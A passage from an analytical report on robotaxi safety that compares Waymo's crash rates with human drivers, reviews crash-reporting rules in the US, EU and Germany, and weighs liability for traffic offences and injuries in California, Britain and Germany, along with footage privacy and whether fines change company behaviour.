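| Cities | Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta | The same without Atlanta | The same without Atlanta |
| Human baseline | Police-reported crashes, weighted towards the areas where Waymo drives most | Police-reported crashes across each urban area | Insurance claims, matched by zip code |
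| Main result | 82% fewer crashes with an injury | 68% fewer crashes that people would report to police | 92% fewer injury claims, 88% fewer property damage claims |

Waymo's staff published the method behind its figures in a peer-reviewed journal, most recently for 56.7 million miles, and the company applies it to each new batch of data. They calculate crash rates for human drivers from police crash records and mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo's cars run, excluding freeways. Because drivers don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, the staff raise the injury crash rate for human drivers.

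Teoh and colleagues handled under-reporting differently. Until June 2025, a federal order made companies report almost any contact, even a car scraping its underside while entering a car park. The researchers read 977 incident reports and removed about a quarter because the car was on private land, a person was driving or there was no real crash. They then asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police, and answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22% of the remaining reports, including 64 involving driverless Waymos. On that basis, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. The 95% interval for the reduction is 60% to 75%.

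Two people could disagree about what a reasonable person reports, but Teoh and colleagues counted every "maybe" against Waymo.

### Who gets hurt less?

Waymo's breakdown by type of crash counts those in which anyone was injured, inside or outside the car.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
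| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

These figures bear on whether robotaxis shift risk from their passengers to people outside. In Waymo's cities, pedestrians and cyclists appear to have benefited about as much as anyone.

Teoh and colleagues could not confirm this. Their 50 million miles included one Waymo crash with a pedestrian and three with cyclists. Waymo's cyclist crash rate was 19% above the human rate, but the interval runs from 62% below the human rate to almost four times that rate. Their baseline also covers whole urban areas, including suburbs where few people cycle, which makes any fleet that stays near the centre look worse on cyclist crashes. Waymo's own analysis uses a weighted baseline that suits this question better, and it includes nine crashes instead of three.

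Almost half of Waymo's injury crashes are rear-end collisions, and usually the other driver hits the Waymo. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did. Other drivers hit Waymos from behind 40% less often than they hit human-driven cars, but that difference could be due to chance.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) avoids the mileage problem by comparing the share of all crashes that each type makes up, so it can include every company that reports to NHTSA. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, as in an unprotected left turn, made up less than half as large a share for driverless cars as for human drivers. That fits Waymo's results at junctions. But these shares don't measure how often the cars crash, and the language model Jang used to sort the written reports agreed with the coded data on crash type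 only 74% of the time.

### Is the comparison fair?

The choice of baseline makes the biggest difference in San Francisco. Waymo assumes that human drivers there would have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, or about 4.6 before the correction for unreported crashes. Teoh and colleagues' uncorrected figure is 1.27, because they include Oakland and the surrounding area. With that lower baseline and the same correction, Waymo's reduction in San Francisco would shrink from 90% to about 64%. That is still a large reduction, and the true figure is probably closer to Waymo's, since its cars drive in the dense city rather than the suburbs.

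The correction for under-reporting matters less. Without it, Waymo's overall reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't apply this correction to airbag crashes, and still finds 82% fewer of them.

Another objection, which also arises over Britain's legal standard, is that the human average includes bad drivers. Teoh and colleagues agree that a lower crash rate than humans does not by itself make a fleet "safe". Waymo replies that it is measuring the change from how people drive now, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Both answers are reasonable, but neither shows how robotaxis compare with a careful and competent driver, which British officials will have to judge. The Swiss Re study helps a little. Waymo still had 90% fewer injury claims when compared with drivers of recent car models, which have better safety equipment.

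Waymo's cars may drive on easier roads than human drivers do. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars travel only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. None of Waymo's five cities gets much snow either. The location weighting helps, but Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages. The figures also leave out freeways, where Waymo's cars kept driving into road works, so a rider who took a Waymo down Route 101 in November 2026 could learn little from them about the safety of that trip.

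Empty cars lower the injury figures because nobody inside can be hurt. In Jang's data, about half of driverless crashes involved an empty car, and this accounted for about 42% of the gap between driverless cars and human drivers in how often a serious crash injured someone. Waymo responds that its counts include people outside the car, and that airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside. The airbag data are therefore good evidence that the cars avoid hard crashes, with or without passengers.

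Dividing crashes by all miles, including those driven empty, gives a lower rate than dividing by miles with a passenger. If 47.9% of Waymo's miles were empty everywhere, as they recently were in California, its injury crashes per mile with a passenger would be about 66% below the rate for people driving themselves. Waymo says total driving would have to grow by more than 80% before its service caused a net increase in crashes, but the arithmetic is wrong. At Waymo's injury rate, a robotaxi replacing a car journey would have to drive more than about 5.6 times as far to increase injury crashes, though the earlier point about train passengers still holds.

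The figures also combine every software version since the service began. Waymo correctly explains that splitting them up would leave too few crashes to analyse, but the combined average could remain excellent despite a bad release like the one in August 2025.

None of these objections comes close to cancelling the reduction in injuries on city streets, but they limit how far the finding can be generalized. Teoh and colleagues warn against applying it to other companies or to cities Waymo enters in the future. The Congressional Research Service noted in March 2026 that researchers still had no agreed method for judging the safety of automated vehicles.

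### What companies must report

The main American source of crash data is the reporting required by NHTSA's Standing General Order, first issued in 2021 and most recently amended in 2025. The order binds the companies that NHTSA has named and served. They must report a crash within five days if it involved a death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. They report less serious crashes monthly.

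Since 16 June 2025, companies have had to report crashes that only damage property if they pass a threshold similar to the one for police reports. Teoh and colleagues welcome the change because it keeps minor crashes from cluttering the data. Waymo's data support their view, since neither vehicle changed speed by even 1 mph in 41% of its reported collisions. Consumer Reports objected that the new version drops some earlier duties and does little about companies that under-report. Cruise, for example, left the dragging out of its first report.

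The duty must also be renewed periodically. In March 2026, NHTSA asked to extend it for three more years, and it took comments until 25 June, according to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes*.

California requires more reporting than the federal government does. Since 2014 it has required test fleets to report collisions with any amount of damage, and outsiders know about Waymo's empty miles and remote assistance stops only because of the state's quarterly reports. California revised these reporting rules in April 2026, and they apply only on its own streets.

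The EU's 2022 regulation requires manufacturers to report to the authorities each year on how an approved system performs, and sooner after serious events. The UN texts also call for monitoring reports. These requirements had produced little to study in Germany, because no Level 4 vehicle had been approved for regular use there by April.

### What the federal reports leave out

The federal order covers only crashes, so its files don't include near misses or blocked ambulances. *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* (Richman, 2026) describes sudden braking in Waymo and Zoox cars that injured test drivers, some of whom needed months off work. Such injuries may never appear in the files if the car touched nothing.

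The reports also contain little information about remote staff. Teoh and colleagues criticise the form's single category for a remote operator because it could mean somebody steering the car or somebody giving it guidance. The public learned from an NTSB investigation that a remote worker in Michigan called 911 after the Santa Monica crash and later directed the car to the kerb.

Companies don't have to report mileage, so for every company except Waymo, the federal files list crashes but not crash rates. The files record only the worst injury in each crash, not how many people were hurt. Researchers have to use a question about seat belts to infer whether the car was empty.

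The company's written account is often the only source on how a crash happened. Jang found that the account did not mention the airbag in at least 20 of 112 crashes in which one went off. The wording of the accounts also affected his results. In 26 crashes, the points of contact showed that the driverless car had struck the other party, but the language model used to read the accounts identified only seven of them.

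Companies can ask NHTSA to keep parts of a crash report confidential. Nearly all the accounts that Teoh and colleagues read had something blacked out, and some were blacked out completely. An account from January 2026, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), describes a car running a red light in Tempe and hitting a Waymo waiting in a queue. The published version gives the time as 3:53 a.m., but the day and street names are blacked out, so it would be hard to check against a police report or a shop's camera footage.

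The coded entries can mislead when read alone. The federal record of the Tempe motorcyclist's death, in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2025), lists a fatality, a motorcycle and a Waymo making a right turn. A reader could easily conclude that the car turned into the motorcyclist.

Some secrecy is reasonable, because rivals could learn from detailed crash accounts where a company's software struggles, and a street address can identify an injured person. But neither reason justifies hiding a whole account. Waymo publishes the day and location of its crashes on its website, which suggests that the blacked-out details are not very sensitive. Teoh and colleagues recommend banning complete redactions and requiring companies to report monthly mileage by location, with separate figures for driverless and supervised driving.

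### What cities ask for and what they get

City officials mostly want to know about events that crash reports leave out, as San Francisco's questions after the power cut showed. Ahsan and colleagues say local agencies in California have very limited authority over automated vehicles, which is why Waymo could decline to answer the city's questions.

Public files can still help a city find some problems. Waymo's downloads list its crashes by date and place and give its total miles for small squares on the map, so a traffic engineer could look for junctions where Waymos crash unusually often for the distance they drive there. The files would not show which streets empty cars circle at night or where they block buses. California's statewide totals include remote assistance stops, but they don't show which junctions need a new sign.

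Cities and schools with better information mostly collected it themselves, as Austin's school district did with its bus cameras. This requires public bodies to spend money monitoring private fleets that already record their own driving.

The easiest improvement would be for each company to give the city a short monthly list of every stop that blocked a lane for more than a few minutes, with the place, time and length of each. A city could request this list without receiving anyone's trip history, but few American cities can require it unless their state gives them the authority.

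### Who gets the cars' footage?

A robotaxi films the street the whole time it is in service. In a city with 1,000 miles of streets, a fleet of 100 cars each driving 200 miles a day would pass an average spot 20 times a day. By 2023, police in San Francisco and the Phoenix area were obtaining this footage with search warrants, and in 2025 Los Angeles police published a Waymo recording while looking for a hit-and-run driver.

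The Tempe crash shows why they want it. Particle News reports that Waymo's cameras recorded the car that fled and that the company gave the car's number plate to the police. Few people would object to sharing footage in a case like that.

A request for all footage from every robotaxi that passed a protest or an abortion clinic would be much more worrying. Police must persuade a judge to get a warrant, but that requirement doesn't apply to the company, which may be free to hand over street footage voluntarily. People walking past haven't accepted the company's terms, as passengers have, and probably won't know they were recorded.

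Passengers give up more privacy than they would in an ordinary taxi, where they can pay cash. The company knows who they are and where they got in and out, and it has cameras in the cabin. Without those cameras, though, the company could not see that a passenger was ill or being assaulted, and there is no driver to help. Limits on how long companies keep the recordings, and on who may watch them, would protect passengers' privacy while keeping the cameras in place.

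The live data that China's regulators receive could help the state track people as quickly as it spots faults in the cars. Elsewhere, an agency can usually check whether a fleet drives safely from records of how the cars behaved, such as how close they passed to cyclists and how hard they braked, without seeing faces, number plates or names. Companies could hand over these records routinely and release video only for a particular crash or under a warrant.

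## Who answers when the car breaks the law or hurts someone?

Even complete footage of a robotaxi's mistake does not determine who has to pay for it or face punishment. In September 2025, police checking for drunk drivers in San Bruno, near San Francisco, saw a Waymo robotaxi make an illegal U-turn. They stopped the car but did not write a ticket because their "citation books don't have a box for 'robot'", the department said in a post quoted by Newsday (2025).

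The U-turn hurt nobody. If the same car later turned left and broke the leg of a woman on a pedestrian crossing, California, Britain and Germany would each treat the two events differently.

### The U-turn

Traffic law punishes drivers with fines and eventually the loss of their licences. California law requires police to issue tickets for moving violations to drivers or operators, according to the Rapid City Post's *California police pull over a self-driving Waymo for an illegal U-turn* (2025). Parking tickets go to the vehicle's owner, so San Francisco could fine Waymo for blocking a bike lane but not for running a red light.

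A state law, AB 1777, was supposed to close this gap. Jalopnik's *Police Can't Ticket Driverless Waymo For Illegal U-Turn* reports that legislators weakened the bill late in the process, so police can report a violation but can't issue a ticket. Since 1 July 2026, an officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law has been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer. Under the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), the officer leaves the notice with the car's registration papers or gives it to staff who come to the scene. The company must forward it to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer considered the driving dangerous. If it doesn't, the DMV can restrict or revoke its permit.

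A notice carries no fine. Under the California Legislature's *Vehicle Code section 38752*, it creates no presumption that the car is unsafe, and the company can contest it. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) says nobody knows what the DMV will do with the notices. Police do not have to send the department a copy, so it relies on the company to report its own offence. A person who made that U-turn would pay a fine and get a point on their licence, although Fox 11 Los Angeles' *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'* described the notices as mirroring the consequences for human drivers.

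There is little evidence of how the notices have worked since July. *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) gives exact totals for Waymo's parking tickets but no number of notices. The DMV did not need one to ban Waymo from freeways in November. Publishing the notices by company and type of offence would at least let people compare fleets. Texas took a simpler approach. In 2017 it made the owner of the driving system the "operator" under traffic law, so police there can ticket the company.

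In Britain, under section 47 of the UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024), a "user-in-charge", meaning someone in the car who could take control, commits no offence through the way the car drives itself. The company that is the car's authorised self-driving entity is responsible for the driving instead. A public register will identify that company for each vehicle, according to the law firm Shakespeare Martineau. The user-in-charge still has a driver's other duties, such as making sure the car is insured.

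For now, the licensed driver on board would get the ticket for the U-turn. Once the full regime starts in 2027, the government could respond with the sanctions listed by the law firm Ashfords, including compliance notices, fines and suspension. Giving false safety information can be a crime if it leads to death or serious injury.

German police also fine whoever drove, but the 2021 law does not make the technical supervisor the driver. If the car chose the U-turn by itself, there is probably nobody to fine for it. The authorities would have to act against the company's permits or show that the company had neglected its own duties. A supervisor who approved the U-turn could be in more trouble than one who knew nothing about it.

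### The broken leg

In California, the injured woman would probably sue for negligence and product liability. For negligence, she must prove that the company failed to take reasonable care, perhaps by releasing software it had barely tested. For product liability, she must show that a defect in the car caused her injury, but she need not prove carelessness. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, notes that state law governs these claims because Congress has not preempted it. Ahsan and colleagues found that the federal government has left liability largely unresolved, although insurance is a basic requirement in all three of their groups of states. California requires $5 million of insurance or an equivalent guarantee.

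Waymo develops the driving system and runs most of its own service, so suing it is fairly straightforward. In Las Vegas, Uber takes the booking, Motional supplies the driving system and Hyundai builds the car, so each company could blame the other two.

In Germany, a vehicle's keeper is liable for injuries caused by its operation, even without fault or a defect, unless the cause was something like a natural disaster. The injured person can claim directly from the keeper's insurer. If an automated system was driving, the law caps what the keeper owes for deaths and injuries at €10 million per crash, twice the usual limit. The injured person's own carelessness can reduce the payment, but a child under ten who ran into the road would normally still receive the full amount.

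British law reaches a similar result through the insurer. Shoosmiths, another law firm, traces this to the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. If an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer compensates the victim first and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer or anyone else responsible. The woman must still show that the car caused the accident, and her own negligence can reduce the payment. The rule has had little use in practice, because Britain has not yet started authorising vehicles under the 2024 Act.

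| | California | Britain, under the full regime | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal U-turn | Notice to the company, with no set penalty | Sanctions against the authorised company or operator | Probably no fine for the manoeuvre itself |
| Who compensates the woman? | The company, if she wins or it settles | The vehicle's insurer | The keeper, through its insurer |
| What must she prove? | Carelessness, or a defect that caused the injury | That the car caused the accident while driving itself | That the car's operation injured her |

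The British and German rules are better for an injured person, especially if the injury is minor. Experts who can examine driving software might cost $100,000, and few lawyers would spend that on a $40,000 claim. But a German insurer can pay without anyone finding out why the car didn't stop. The insurer is then left to investigate, and it may also decide that a dispute with the manufacturer is not worth the cost.

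### What the EU changes on 9 December

An insurer seeking reimbursement, or a victim with losses above the German cap, can bring a product liability claim against the manufacturer. The new Product Liability Directive replaces the EU's 1985 rules on these claims for products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. First commercial use counts as putting a product into service, so the directive covers a robotaxi company that never sells a car.

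Software now counts as a product, whether it comes with the car or arrives later as an update. When judging whether a product is defective, courts must consider its ability to keep learning after release. A manufacturer can defend itself by showing that the defect did not exist when it released the product. It can no longer use this defence if the defect came from an update under its control, or from its failure to provide an update needed for safety. Waymo's school-bus fault, introduced by a software release, is the kind of defect this rule would cover.

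The directive also lets a court order the company to disclose relevant evidence, in a form the woman can understand, once she has presented enough facts to make her claim plausible. The order must be proportionate and protect trade secrets. She might ask for the car's log, the list of hazards in its safety case and the tests of that software version. American claimants have long had similar access through pre-trial discovery, which is partly why carmakers asked NHTSA to keep their safety analyses out of court.

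If the company refuses, the court presumes that the car was defective. It presumes the same if the car had an obvious malfunction or broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. In technically complex cases, the court also presumes a defect if the claimant would face excessive difficulty proving one but shows that one was likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

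Companies can still avoid liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, unless a country has removed this defence. Robotaxis already in service stay under the old rules, although a large enough software update may count as putting a new product into service. Britain has left the EU and its 1987 law follows the old directive, so a British insurer that has paid the woman may find it harder than a German one to recover the money.

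### Proving a defect in a learned model

Mondaq reports that American claimants' lawyers are beginning to argue that an automated vehicle is defective if it does not operate as a reasonable consumer would expect. A jury can apply that test without understanding neural networks. Most people would expect a robotaxi to stop for someone on a crossing in daylight, but they may have no clear expectation if the person stepped out from behind a lorry at dusk.

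Courts then usually weigh the risks and benefits of the design. California law is unusually favourable to claimants because, once the woman shows that the design contributed to her injury, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. If engineers had written a rule that the car could turn with 70 metres of clear road, her expert could argue for 90 metres, and the jury could compare the two. A learned planner may contain no such number, so her expert would have to replay the crash in simulation with the exact software version, then retrain the model on, say, more pedestrians at dusk and see whether the car stops. The company could reply, perhaps correctly, that the retrained model drives worse in other situations.

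The company would also point to its safety record. If its cars injure far fewer people than human drivers do, that is good evidence that the design is beneficial overall. But it isn't evidence against the claim that a cheap change would have prevented this injury and kept the benefit.

A company that updates its fleet's software every few weeks will nearly always have changed the driving model before a trial. California's state courts let juries in strict liability cases hear about fixes made after the injury, but federal courts generally don't allow such evidence as proof of a defect, partly because companies might otherwise hesitate to make repairs.

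### Ten seconds to take over

Unlike a robotaxi, a Level 3 car can ask its driver to take over, and UN Regulation 157 gives the driver about ten seconds to respond. At 95 km/h, the car travels 264 metres in that time. It could hit a stopped vehicle six seconds after the request, when the driver has put down her phone but is still working out what is happening.

In Britain, the person in the driving seat keeps her immunity until the time allowed for the handover runs out, after which she is responsible for the driving like anyone else. In Germany, a person using a Level 3 system is still legally the driver. She may look away from the road, but must take over without delay when the car alerts her to do so or when the circumstances make it obvious that she should. A court could therefore blame her for ignoring flashing lights ahead even if the car had not yet alerted her.

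The British rule is clearer for drivers, who need to know when they can safely stop paying attention. The German rule may prevent some crashes, since it gives drivers a reason to react to dangers the car has missed. Both depend on an accurate record of who was in control. German law requires the car to store the time and place of each handover and each request for the driver to take over.

### When the human in the loop gets the blame

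California's April 2026 rules set qualifications for remote staff, including those who support vehicles authorised for deployment. Remote assistants need training and a driving licence. Remote drivers also need three years' experience and a clean record. According to the California State Assembly, foreign licences count, so staff can work abroad. The rules limit hours for remote drivers of heavy trucks but not for remote drivers of cars. By contrast, taxi drivers in California must take a break of at least six hours after 12 hours of driving.

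These rules do not settle who is responsible for bad advice. In Austin, a Waymo passed a school bus after acting on a remote worker's wrong answer. If it had hit a child, the family could have sued the company, because employers are normally liable for their employees' carelessness at work. Whether the worker was careless would depend on what the screen showed, how the prompt was worded and how much time the worker had to answer. Companies should therefore have to keep records of all three.

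Germany requires the keeper to insure the technical supervisor, which gives the supervisor some financial protection but does not help against a criminal charge. German prosecutors can charge people but not companies.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this problem the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her analogy, a human operator with little control absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the company behind it.

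The best-known example is the death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. An Uber test car, a modified Volvo, hit her at night as she walked her bicycle across the road. The software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her. Uber had turned off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking for when Uber's system was driving, and had cut the staff in each car from two to one. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking at her phone. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber but charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

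The case only partly supports Elish's claim. Vasquez's job was to watch the road, and federal investigators named her distraction as the probable cause, but they also criticised Uber's weak oversight. Blame also looks less one-sided in civil law. Uber settled with Herzberg's family within days, and in 2025 a Miami jury found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal crash in which the driver had relied on its Autopilot while reaching for his phone. Operators are most at risk in criminal law, because prosecutors find it easier to explain one person's inattention to a jury than a series of decisions by engineers and managers.

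### Do penalties change how the software drives?

Parking tickets are the best available test of whether ordinary fines deter violations, and the results are discouraging. Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026) reports that Waymo received 589 parking tickets in San Francisco in 2024, 4,178 in 2025 and 4,131 by 19 July 2026. The weekly rate rose by about 80% between 2025 and 2026, while the company's Bay Area fleet grew by about half in a year. The fines averaged $115, or roughly $2 a day for each car in the Bay Area, which is often less than the price of an hour at a downtown meter.

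One stretch of road near Pier 39 accounted for 577 tickets. Waymo could presumably have stopped its cars from waiting there. The company says it is working on its parking, but the fines, which it pays through a city programme for fleets, give it little reason to hurry.

Compensation for injuries is larger, but it can still be too small to change a company's decisions. Waymo's cars have been in a pedestrian crash with an injury about once every 39 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars with that record, driving 7.3 million miles a year, would have one roughly every five years. If the company paid $500,000 in compensation for each crash, it would pay an average of about $94,000 a year. Suppose that driving more slowly near crossings would prevent all of these crashes but take ten minutes of paid work a day from each car. At $20 an hour, the fleet would lose about $122,000 a year, so a company that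 weighed only compensation against lost income would not slow down.

Companies also worry about punitive damages, publicity and regulators, and these probably matter more. Cruise reportedly paid between $8 million and $12 million to the woman its car dragged. It also paid about $2.1 million in penalties to federal and state authorities, mostly over what it had failed to tell them. Neither sum was decisive, because General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise. But the permit suspension immediately stopped Cruise's driverless cars in California.

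Insurance could in theory work better, because a company pays for its risk before anyone is hurt. *Insuring Autonomy* (2026), a presentation to state legislators by the American insurers' association APCIA, lists assessing "systems rather than drivers" as one of the main changes facing insurers. Insurers judge drivers on years of claims, but a software version may last only weeks, and one bad release can affect every car at once. The largest fleet operators can insure themselves, so they may never pay an outside insurer's premium. No public evidence shows that a premium has changed how a robotaxi drives. Even for human drivers, economists disagree about whether deaths rose in American states that restricted lawsuits after crashes.

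Liability only puts pressure on companies if injured people can afford to bring claims. Uber, which offers other companies' robotaxis on its app, filed a California ballot measure that would restrict the fees lawyers take from a client's winnings, according to Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*. The campaign group opposes the measure because it sees it as a shield against liability. Lower fees would leave successful claimants with more of their money, but lawyers would have less reason to take cases that require expensive experts, such as cases about a learned driving model.
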